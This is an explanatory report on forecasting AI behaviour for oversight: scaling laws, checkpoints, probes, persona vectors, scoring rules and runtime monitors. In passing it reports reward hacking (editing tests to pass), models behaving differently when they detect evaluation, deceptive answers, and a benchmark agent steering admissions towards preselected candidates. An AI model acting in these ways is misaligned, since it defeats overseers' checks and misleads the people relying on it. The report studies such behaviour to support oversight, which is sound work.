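# Predictive oversight of AI systems: which observations forecast later behaviour

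## What separates a forecast of behaviour from a description

Predictive oversight of an AI system means using current measurements of the system to forecast its later behaviour, early enough for someone to act on the forecast. Most measurements of AI systems only describe the system as it is now. Suppose a team pauses halfway through training a language model and puts several thousand questions to a saved copy. If the team reports that 4% of the copy's answers are deceptive, it is describing that copy. It would be making a forecast if it said that, with probability 0.7, over 10% of the model's answers will be deceptive if training continues for another 1,000 steps. That forecast is about a model that does not exist yet, and the team can check it after those steps.

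A developer who releases the model because 4% looks tolerable has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the public will get deceptive answers at about the rate the testers did. That assumption turns the 4% into a forecast. It may be right, but the test did not establish it. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), a summary of an international review of AI risks, reports that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in real use.

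*Descriptive monitoring* measures what a system does or is like now. *Predictive monitoring* uses these measurements to predict what the system will do or be like at a later time or in a different setting, in a form that someone can score afterwards. The *overseer* is the person, team, institution or other automated system that judges whether training or use of the system may continue.

A complete forecast has five parts: an observation, the system it comes from, a behaviour, a later time or changed condition, and a probability or rate. "This model may become deceptive" has no time and no number, so no later event could count against it. The changed condition can be new users or access to new tools, even if the model's weights stay the same. In the example above, 10% is a rate, the share of answers that will be deceptive, while 0.7 is the forecaster's probability that the rate will get that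 high.

The distinction also holds within a single task. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a test built from 1,000 paired step-by-step accounts of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions). In each account that ends badly, it marks the step where the first openly unethical act occurs. A monitor that reads only the steps before that point has to predict the act, while one that reads the whole account only has to detect it. In one case, an agent handling PhD admissions publishes criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how well applicants fit the faculty. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they make it easier to admit candidates whom someone has already picked.

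### What there is to observe

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its behaviour comes from training, usually in stages, rather than from hand-written rules. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs the network over a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the words that come next. The remaining prediction error is called the *loss*. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues this procedure on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developers want. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that uses fewer computing resources, trains a small add-on to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts without example answers, a scorer (a program, or a second model trained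 on human preferences) gives each attempt a *reward*, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Developers control only a few training settings. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the choice of optimiser, the learning rate and the order of the data among them. It says that the field has no concise predictive theory connecting the millions of small updates to the model's final behaviour.

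This report refers repeatedly to two ways training can go wrong. *Reward hacking* is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, as when a model that should repair a program edits the program's tests so that they pass. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data with only a narrow flaw. An overseer often cannot tell from reading the data whether emergent misalignment will arise. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) treats this as a forecasting problem in the sense above. Before anyone trains a model on the dataset, an AI system reads it and gives a probability for each kind of failure. An audit of the trained model then shows which failures appeared.

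Each stage produces something researchers can observe. Developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at one moment of training. As the network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called *activations*, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read some property from them. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers can also observe the behaviour itself, which varies between attempts because a model chooses its words partly at random. The *elicitation probability* of a behaviour is the chance that any one response to a fixed input shows it, which can be estimated by sampling the model many times. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries, a tester who tries it ten times will almost certainly miss it.

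According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour to match. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*, and it complicates most of these observations. Where it is present, test results can accurately describe how the model behaves in tests and still be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

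### Four conditions for a useful observation

Plenty of observations correlate with later misbehaviour and are still of no use to an overseer.

To count as a forecast, an observation has to come early enough to act on. *Lead time* is the interval between the warning and the behaviour, and how much an overseer needs depends on the remedy. Stopping a training run takes minutes, while assembling a cleaner dataset may take weeks. UK AISI argues for forecasting during training because a developer who sees a harmful tendency coming can intervene before it does damage and before spending more on training. A signal that appears only in the finished model comes too late to correct the training run, although it may be in time to stop a release.

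The link between observation and behaviour also needs testing on cases that were not used to find it. A researcher who compares fifty internal measurements with the outcomes of twenty past runs should expect two or three of them to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Fixing the rule first and then applying it to new runs guards against this. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research funder's agenda, makes a related distinction between *construct validity* (the test measures the property it is meant to measure) and *predictive validity* (the result predicts behaviour in deployment). A test can measure deception correctly and still fail to predict whether a model will deceive in deployment. The agenda's open questions include which observable signals best predict later misbehaviour.

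The forecast also has to beat a *baseline*, a trivial rule such as "no change since the last checkpoint" or "the average rate". Such rules are harder to beat than they sound, because a model that deceived 4% of the time yesterday will probably deceive about 4% of the time tomorrow. Someone who predicts no change every day will build up an excellent record but will miss the day when the rate jumps.

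Finally, the link has to hold when the model, training recipe or use changes. This is the hardest condition to check, because nobody has yet tested the next model. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the science of AI, gives reasons to doubt that such links will always hold. Behaviours found in one model may be missing from another trained on slightly different data. Even runs that differ only in their random starting point can develop different internal mechanisms, and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a probe or warning sign from one run will work on another without testing it.

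### How to score a forecast

A probability of 0.7 can be tested against a hundred outcomes, but a single outcome cannot show that it was wrong. In a set of 100 training runs, for example, 20 might go bad.

If 80 of 100 runs go well, a forecaster who says "fine" every time is 80% accurate. That accuracy is useless to an overseer, who would never stop a bad run by relying on these forecasts. Accuracy also doesn't reflect confidence, since forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same prediction.

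The *Brier score* keeps that information. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a bad run as 1 and a good run as 0, so lower is better. Someone who knows only the average rate and says 0.2 every time has a squared gap of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 on each of the 20 bad runs and 0.2² = 0.04 on each of the 80 good ones. The total over the hundred runs is 12.8 + 3.2 = 16, which gives a baseline score of 0.16.

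Suppose a forecaster with a real signal assigns a probability of 0.8 to 15 of the bad runs and 5 good ones, and 0.1 to the remaining 5 bad and 75 good runs. The penalties are 15 × 0.04, 5 × 0.64, 5 × 0.81 and 75 × 0.01, which add up to 8.6. Dividing by the 100 runs gives a score of 0.086, a little over half the baseline.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true probability, but the second does not depend on the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A forecaster who knows the bias still has an expected score of 0.21. A score above zero may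 therefore reflect chance as well as the forecaster's ignorance, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecaster ranks runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run got a higher probability than a randomly chosen good run, with ties counting half. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one bad run and one good run. The forecaster with the signal orders 1,125 of them correctly, ties on 450 and gets 25 backwards, so its AUROC is (1,125 + 225) / 1,600, or about 0.84. The constant forecast of 0.2 ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

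*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Of the 20 runs rated 0.8, 15 went bad, which is 75%. Of the 80 rated 0.1, 5 went bad, about 6%. The stated probabilities were slightly too high in both groups, and the average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.04. Calibration alone is not enough to make a forecast useful, because the constant forecast of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated (20 of the 100 runs went bad) but gives every run the same probability.

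| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fine" (probability 0) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 or 0.1, from a signal | 90% | 0.086 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

(For accuracy, any probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the run goes bad.)

An overseer eventually has to act, and can then make two kinds of error. If the overseer stops every run rated 0.8, the 5 good runs it stops are *false positives* and the 5 bad runs it lets continue are *false negatives*. It stops 15 of 20 bad runs, a true positive rate of 0.75, and lets 75 of 80 good runs continue, a true negative rate of about 0.94.

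Those rates don't show how the share of false alarms grows when bad runs are rare. If only 20 runs in 1,000 go bad and the signal works as well as before, the overseer still catches 15 of the 20 but also stops about 61 good runs, so four alarms in five are false, even though the AUROC is still 0.84. For much rarer behaviours, the Brier score is uninformative too. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, always forecasting "never" gives a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. Researchers then compare the forecast and realised rates by their ratio. The *multiplicative error* is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 1 in 4,000, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 16,000 both have a multiplicative error of 4.

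*PreAct-Bench* shows how much a baseline matters. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of bad cases caught. Human readers reached 0.907 from the innocent-looking early steps alone, and a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, reached 0.774. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas. Always answering "unethical" would give the same score, because on balanced pairs it catches every bad case and is right half the time. So the small model had very probably learned nothing about the task. Specialised safety filters, which developers train to flag openly harmful content, averaged between 0.18 and 0.26, which means they missed most of the bad cases.

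The human figure is somewhat inflated because it excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. A language model also wrote all the accounts to order, and real agents may leave fewer or different clues than the invented ones.

### The charge that AI research rarely predicts

Although scoring is this simple, Biderman and colleagues argue that the literature contains almost no scored forecasts. Researchers describe in great detail how a model behaves after training, but they seldom commit to a prediction beforehand. When a model turns out badly, they usually patch it with further fine-tuning or filters. The paper's title describes this habit with a film-makers' phrase for leaving mistakes made on set for the editors to repair.

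Biderman and colleagues illustrate prediction with Charles Darwin's moth. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and concluded that some moth there must have a proboscis long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth over four decades later. Biderman and colleagues consider such predictions rare in AI, with the main exception being the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and computing budget. They also praise work on memorisation, the tendency of models to reproduce training text word for word. Researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, an instructive failure that a description written after the fact could not have produced. Later studies with better methods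 confirmed the hypothesis.

The paper proposes a ladder of three abilities for judging progress. *Predicting* means using the setup of a training run to state what some property of the resulting model will be, preferably before the run starts and at the latest before it ends. *Intervening* means recognising during the run that it is heading towards a bad result, and redirecting it. *Designing*, the top rung, means choosing the property first and building a procedure that reliably produces it. Nobody is close to doing this even for simple properties. For example, a developer might want an image generator to depict women in each profession as often as labour statistics say they work in it. Matching the share of women in the training data to that target does not achieve this, and no current training method does.

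Biderman and colleagues warn about the lowest level of prediction, where one can fit a curve to past runs and predict the next one without understanding what drives the result. They think the field should outgrow this kind of opaque success. They consider the objections that engineering works well enough without theory, that neural networks are too complicated to have a theory, that AI systems will find reliable methods which humans need not understand, and that safety work cannot wait. They concede much of the last objection, agreeing that short-term fixes are often necessary.

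Their evidence comes from case studies in four research areas, not a count of published predictions, so "rarely" is an informed judgement, though it seems a fair one. But an overseer has less reason than a scientist to mind an unexplained curve. If a rule has correctly predicted nine of the last ten runs, none of which was used to derive it, that is a good reason to pause the eleventh even if nobody knows why the rule works. The lack of an explanation becomes a problem when the developer changes the recipe. Without knowing what drives the curve, nobody can tell which changes will break it, so the overseer finds out only after a forecast has failed.

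### Predictive monitoring in engineering

Engineers who build cars and aircraft have worked on a version of this problem for longer. Traditional *runtime monitoring* checks whether a running system has broken a safety rule. *Predictive* runtime monitoring extrapolates the system's state, such as its position, speed and altitude, to check whether it is about to break one, so that a backup controller can take over.

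In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) forecast the behaviour of systems whose inner workings are unknown. Their monitor estimates speed from the last two observed positions, acceleration from the last three, and so on up to a chosen order, then projects the path forward with a polynomial. If it uses only speed and acceleration, the predicted position is the current position plus speed times time plus half the acceleration times time squared. The baseline is *time to collision*, a standard measure in driving research that uses speed alone and so assumes that the vehicle goes straight on.

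The new monitor and the baseline were both tested on simulated model racing cars that must keep half a metre from the edge of the track. With controllers that follow a planned path, and a horizon of half a second, the new monitor had a true positive rate of 0.999 and a true negative rate of 0.986, against 0.954 and 0.958 for the baseline. With controllers that steer towards open space, and so drive less smoothly, the new monitor still caught more violations than the baseline, but it also raised more false alarms.

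Predicting further ahead produced more false alarms for both kinds of controller. When the horizon doubled to one second, false alarms rose from 1.25% to 9% of all time steps for the smooth controllers, and from 4.7% to 23% for the jerky ones. This is consistent with the bound on the prediction error, which contains a term that grows as a power of the time ahead.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, start from the time the system needs to react. One of their cases is an aircraft that taxis by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. The monitor forecasts a safety metric, the distance from the line minus 5 metres, which reaches zero at the moment of violation. It forecasts a probability distribution and bases its warning on the unsafe tail, on the reasoning that a missed violation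 is far worse than a needless stop. Predictions were most accurate when the monitor forecast only as far ahead as the minimum reaction time.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies the approach to language models. A user writes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "process no transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation". A language model labels the events as they occur, and a conventional algorithm tracks whether the rule still holds. The predictive version estimates the probability that a given pattern will appear within the next k steps, for instance by sampling. If 10 of 50 simulated continuations broke the rule, the estimate would be 0.2. Another component can then change the agent's inputs or replace its output. In the paper's experiments, this significantly reduced violations while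 largely preserving the agents' task performance.

The analogy between machines and AI agents is limited. A racing car cannot move ten metres off the track in a hundredth of a second, and extrapolating its path depends on that smoothness. Nothing comparable limits how far an agent's conduct can shift from one action to the next. The engineering monitors are also designed on the assumption that the controller stays the same during monitoring, whereas an overseer of training wants to forecast the behaviour of a model whose weights change with every step.

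### "Predictable AI" and what followed

In 2023, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposed making prediction a research field of its own. It defines the subject as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators" of AI systems, meaning measurable outcomes such as correctness or safety. It writes a forecast as p(V at time t + h | H up to time t), the probability of an outcome V at horizon h, given the history H of systems, users, tasks and results so far. It defines unpredictability as the best expected score, such as the Brier score, that any forecaster within a given budget can achieve. The definition includes a budget because a more powerful forecaster may detect patterns that a simple one would miss.

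The paper's main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads, another fails in fog, two fail on some combination of these conditions, and two fail with no visible pattern. Although their average performance is identical, a passenger can safely use the car that fails in fog by staying at home when it is foggy, but cannot plan around random failures. The paper concludes that predictability deserves priority over performance, but acknowledges that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The goal is a system that is both good and predictable, and these two aims can conflict.

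It also separates *anticipative* forecasters, which run before the system produces an output, from *reactive* ones, which judge the output before anyone uses it. Reactive judgement is easier, but it requires running the system first, which may take a lot of resources or be the very thing to avoid.

An example in the paper shows how the choice of baseline affects how impressive a result looks. The task was to predict whether AI agents would succeed at navigation puzzles from a competition. Always predicting the more common outcome gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the forecast lowered the score to 0.248, and using each agent's own past success rate lowered it to 0.176. A trained forecaster that also used features of each puzzle, such as the size and distance of the reward, reached 0.148. Most of its improvement over the overall success rate therefore came from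 knowing which agent was playing, which a comparison with the first baseline alone would not show.

Two projects from 2025 took the idea further for language models. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests how well an external forecaster, or "assessor", can tell from a prompt alone whether a given model will answer it acceptably. It warns that people may trust a model paired with an assessor too much, confusing "safer" with "safe". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature*) rated over 16,000 test questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. It then trained a simple forecaster for each of 15 language models to predict success or failure from those ratings.

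A model's overall accuracy, the figure developers usually publish, predicts which questions the model will get right no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), because it assigns every question the same probability. The demand-based forecasters averaged an AUROC of about 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks held out of their training and 0.75 on entire benchmarks held out. The calibration gap widened from 0.01 to 0.04 across these tests. The link therefore survived a change of material, which is the fourth condition, but it weakened. The loss on unfamiliar benchmarks came mainly from reasoning models, the newer kind that write a chain of thought before answering.

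These forecasts concern ability, meaning whether a model can answer a question correctly. Misbehaviour also depends on propensity, meaning what a model tends to do among the things it can do. A high ability score for modelling other minds suggests that a model could mislead a user, but doesn't estimate how often it will. *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, names propensities as a future extension of the method.

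## Forecasting from smaller models and early checkpoints

Pretraining loss is the one property of a language model that developers routinely forecast before training begins. To get the scaling law for a recipe, they train a series of smaller models and fit a curve to the final losses. They then read off the loss to expect from the large model. The most common form of the curve is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

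N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of *tokens* (words and word fragments) in the training text. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from the small runs. E is the *irreducible loss*, which no amount of training removes, because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word.

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. If the developer picks the best split at every budget, the loss above E falls as a power of the compute:

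L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

For example, if α = β = 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by about 29%. The plot of loss above E against compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and forecasters extend this line to predict the loss at higher compute.

The formula is simple, but fitting the line correctly has been hard. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing power should increase model size much faster than training data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained on too little text. Other researchers later traced the contradiction to details such as which weights each team counted and how carefully it tuned its small models.

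Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning matters. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on models of 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer fixes before a run, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Light tuning therefore hurts the smallest models most, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

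Even a well-tuned law forecasts reliably only over a limited range. When Lourie and colleagues refitted the law to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. A distant forecast depends mostly on E, and small runs provide little information about E because their losses are far above it.

### Departures from the curve

Biderman and colleagues report, based on private conversations, that AI companies compare the loss early in a training run with the predicted loss and look for a fault when the two differ. The researchers found no clear public account of this practice.

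*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) offers a more sensitive version. It rescales each model's loss curve so that all the curves end at the same value. For well-tuned models of different sizes, the rescaled curves lie almost on top of one another. The paper measures their disagreement at each point in training by dividing the standard deviation of the rescaled losses by their mean. When the models are well tuned, most of this disagreement comes from chance differences between runs, so a much larger value is suspicious. A badly chosen setting can visibly separate the curves even if it hardly affects the final loss. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same agreement in families of language models trained with practical recipes, and used departures from the shared curve as an early sign of trouble.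 The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so the overseer has to rescale its curve using a predicted one.

A departure reveals a fault that has already begun to affect the run. Predicting a fault beforehand is harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs, gave forecasters the first 20% of each along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score compares a forecaster's average error with that of a baseline that predicts no change, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. On loss curves, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, so its average error was about a third of the baseline's. The best conventional curve fitter, which had no information about the experiments, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best score was 0.43.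 Forecasters also did better when they had related past runs to compare, which cut the error on loss curves by 39%.

But no method reliably distinguished the runs that would later fail from the healthy ones. This is a serious gap for an overseer, who cares most about the exceptions. Loss also has a more basic limitation as a safety signal, because two models can have the same loss while one is far more likely to deceive its users.

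### From loss to ability

A smooth fall in loss need not bring a smooth rise in ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting one step right | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing all ten | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

If p is the success rate on each step, the success rate on whole tasks stays near zero while p climbs from 0.5 to 0.7, then jumps from 3% to 60% as p keeps rising. Scoring single steps would show steady progress throughout.

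This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from the choice of metric, since the share of exactly correct answers can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that this explains only some of the reported cases. Later researchers also found sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) describes work that compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some hard tasks, performance stays at chance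 until the loss falls below a threshold.

If the metric causes the jump, an overseer can get earlier warning by switching to a finer one. If there is a real threshold, the overseer can learn where it is only after some model has crossed it.

Small runs do not always predict benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. On a test of common sense, the scores of one team's models rose and then fell while those of another team's improved predictably, although the two teams had used several of the same training corpora.

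A more encouraging result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that random guessing counts as zero. They fitted A and α separately for each benchmark on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. They also tried a more flexible curve with a bend in it. The average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, include these:

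| Benchmark | Power law | Curve with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all twelve benchmarks | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Apple team held the recipe fixed, with one architecture, one data mix and 20 training tokens per weight, while the results on the 46 tasks came from models trained on several corpora. The newer paper on small-scale experiments also depends on fixed pretraining data, because models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities only when that data is the same. A forecast of a benchmark score can be accurate to within a few points for models trained with one recipe but useless for models trained with another.

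The Apple method has another limitation that matters more for safety. Krajewski and colleagues excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are mostly noise. This is sensible for planning a product, but if every small model scores at chance on a dangerous task, the method has no data to fit. Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial solution in 2024. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used it to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute.

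Some jumps are not visible in the average loss. If a skill affects one token in a thousand, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by only 0.003. With many such skills arriving at different times, the average looks smooth even though the model learns each one abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe a method called POLCA that recovers these jumps. It splits the changes in each example's loss into components, one for each of the main directions in which the weights move during training, and then groups examples whose losses change together. The groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth. POLCA finds jumps only after they happen, so it does not forecast them, but it gives overseers a reason to track losses by type of example as well as in total.

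### What early checkpoints reveal

A large model's behaviour can also be forecast from its own partly trained checkpoints, and for at least one behaviour, memorisation, these predict better than smaller models. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers tried to forecast which passages of the training text a large model would be able to recite. The model's own intermediate checkpoints predicted this more accurately than smaller models that had finished training.

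In this task, missing a memorised passage means paying for a full model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. The researchers therefore tried to catch as many memorised passages as possible, but concluded that their method still missed too many. One likely reason, according to later work, is that memorisation rises sharply at the end of training and models gradually forget earlier passages unless they are trained on them again, so a mid-run checkpoint lacks information about what the final stage will add.

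Checkpoints also show that language models learn in a regular order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints with simple *n-gram* statistics, which predict a word from how often it follows the previous n − 1 words. Early in training, the models' predictions correlate best with plain word frequency. They then move towards two-word statistics, then three-word statistics, and so on up to five, and away from the shorter patterns. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights and used one of three architectures, the *transformer* (the standard design for language models), Mamba or RWKV. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities.

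Because of this regularity, one can predict with some confidence, from an early checkpoint of a new model, which statistics its predictions will resemble next. But a phase that every run passes through does not help an overseer tell which runs will end badly. The variance that the three measures leave unexplained may be small and still include most of what an overseer worries about.

Character traits offer a more specific signal. To find a *persona direction*, researchers prompt a model to write as, say, a malicious character and then as a harmless one, average the activations for each, and subtract the harmless average from the malicious one. Adding the difference to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open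 model, for four traits: malice, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), rudeness and humour. They could extract working directions after 0.22% of pretraining. Malice reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They still steered the finished model, and the results were qualitatively the same on a second model, Apertus-8B.

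The experiment shows that a direction found early will still work as a control later, which helps with monitoring or steering the trait. It does not forecast how often the finished model will behave maliciously without being steered. Later training has a large influence on that. Malice and sycophancy became harder to induce only when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers also track movement along such directions during fine-tuning, which is more directly linked to later behaviour.

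### Stages of development

*Developmental interpretability* studies how the mechanisms inside a network form and change during training, whereas most other interpretability research examines finished models. Proponents of the developmental approach hope that training passes through recognisable stages and that an overseer could intervene before a harmful one begins.

Its main measure is the *local learning coefficient*, λ(θ*), where θ* stands for the trained weights. Consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss exceeds the loss at θ* by less than a small amount ε, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks approximately as

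V(ε) ∝ ε^λ(θ*)

leaving aside a factor that changes much more slowly. The coefficient is therefore the rate at which the low-loss region closes up around the trained weights.

In a network with two weights, if the loss rises as θ₁² + θ₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the second weight has no effect and the loss rises only as θ₁², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much, so the network is in effect simpler than its number of weights suggests. Researchers cannot compute V(ε) directly for millions of weights, so they estimate λ by sampling weight settings around θ* and recording how far the loss rises.

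Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient through the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights. The coefficient's trend changed when known internal structures formed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) divides the same model's training into five stages, LM1 to LM5. LM1 ends at step 900, LM3 at step 9,000, LM4 at step 17,500 and LM5 at the end of training, step 49,900.

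The best-understood development happens in LM3 and LM4, when the model forms an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" has appeared once and "the" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". It uses two cooperating *attention heads*, components that draw information from earlier tokens. The first links each token to the one before it, and the second uses that link to find what followed the current token last time.

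Wang and colleagues also mapped how strongly each attention head contributes to predicting different kinds of token. They noticed a cluster of spaces and line breaks that separates from the rest of the map during training. Nobody had reported this structure before, and they called it the "spacing fin". Three more runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's initial weights and data order) developed in much the same way.

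These findings describe runs that had already finished. To turn a stage such as LM4 into a forecast, someone would have to predict, early in a new run, when its induction circuit will form, and then let the run continue. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the evidence for the local learning coefficient was still largely retrospective and that nobody had yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

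### Forecasting a transition in an unseen run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. Howe tried to forecast the training step at which each would acquire induction, measured by a sharp gain in copying repeated sequences. The forecast used a simple signal, the strength of the attention head that links each token to the previous one. This head forms before induction does.

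Howe's rule raises an alarm when this strength reaches 0.10. The alarms went off in almost the same order across runs as induction appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median lead time of 975 steps, about 15% of training. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

Howe then fixed the rule that induction would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Induction arrived within this interval on all ten new runs of a wider model and on nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. The rule failed when Howe changed the pace of learning. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text per update) more than doubled the delay. Over 80 runs, the alarm came at a roughly constant proportion of the time to induction, about 84%. A revised rule based on this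 proportion, fixed in advance, was right on all five runs at a new learning rate.

These are real forecasts, but they are less impressive when compared with a constant guess. In the original 30 runs, induction always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing step 6,525 every time would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Howe's 300-step intervals improve on that considerably, though the timing varied little between seeds.

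False alarms were a larger problem. Howe built a second kind of language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The first head formed anyway, and the rule raised a false alarm on all ten. Requiring a small behavioural improvement at the same time as the internal signal removed every false alarm. The forecast therefore depended on knowing why the signal appears, and Howe found the flaw only by deliberately training models that could not develop the ability.

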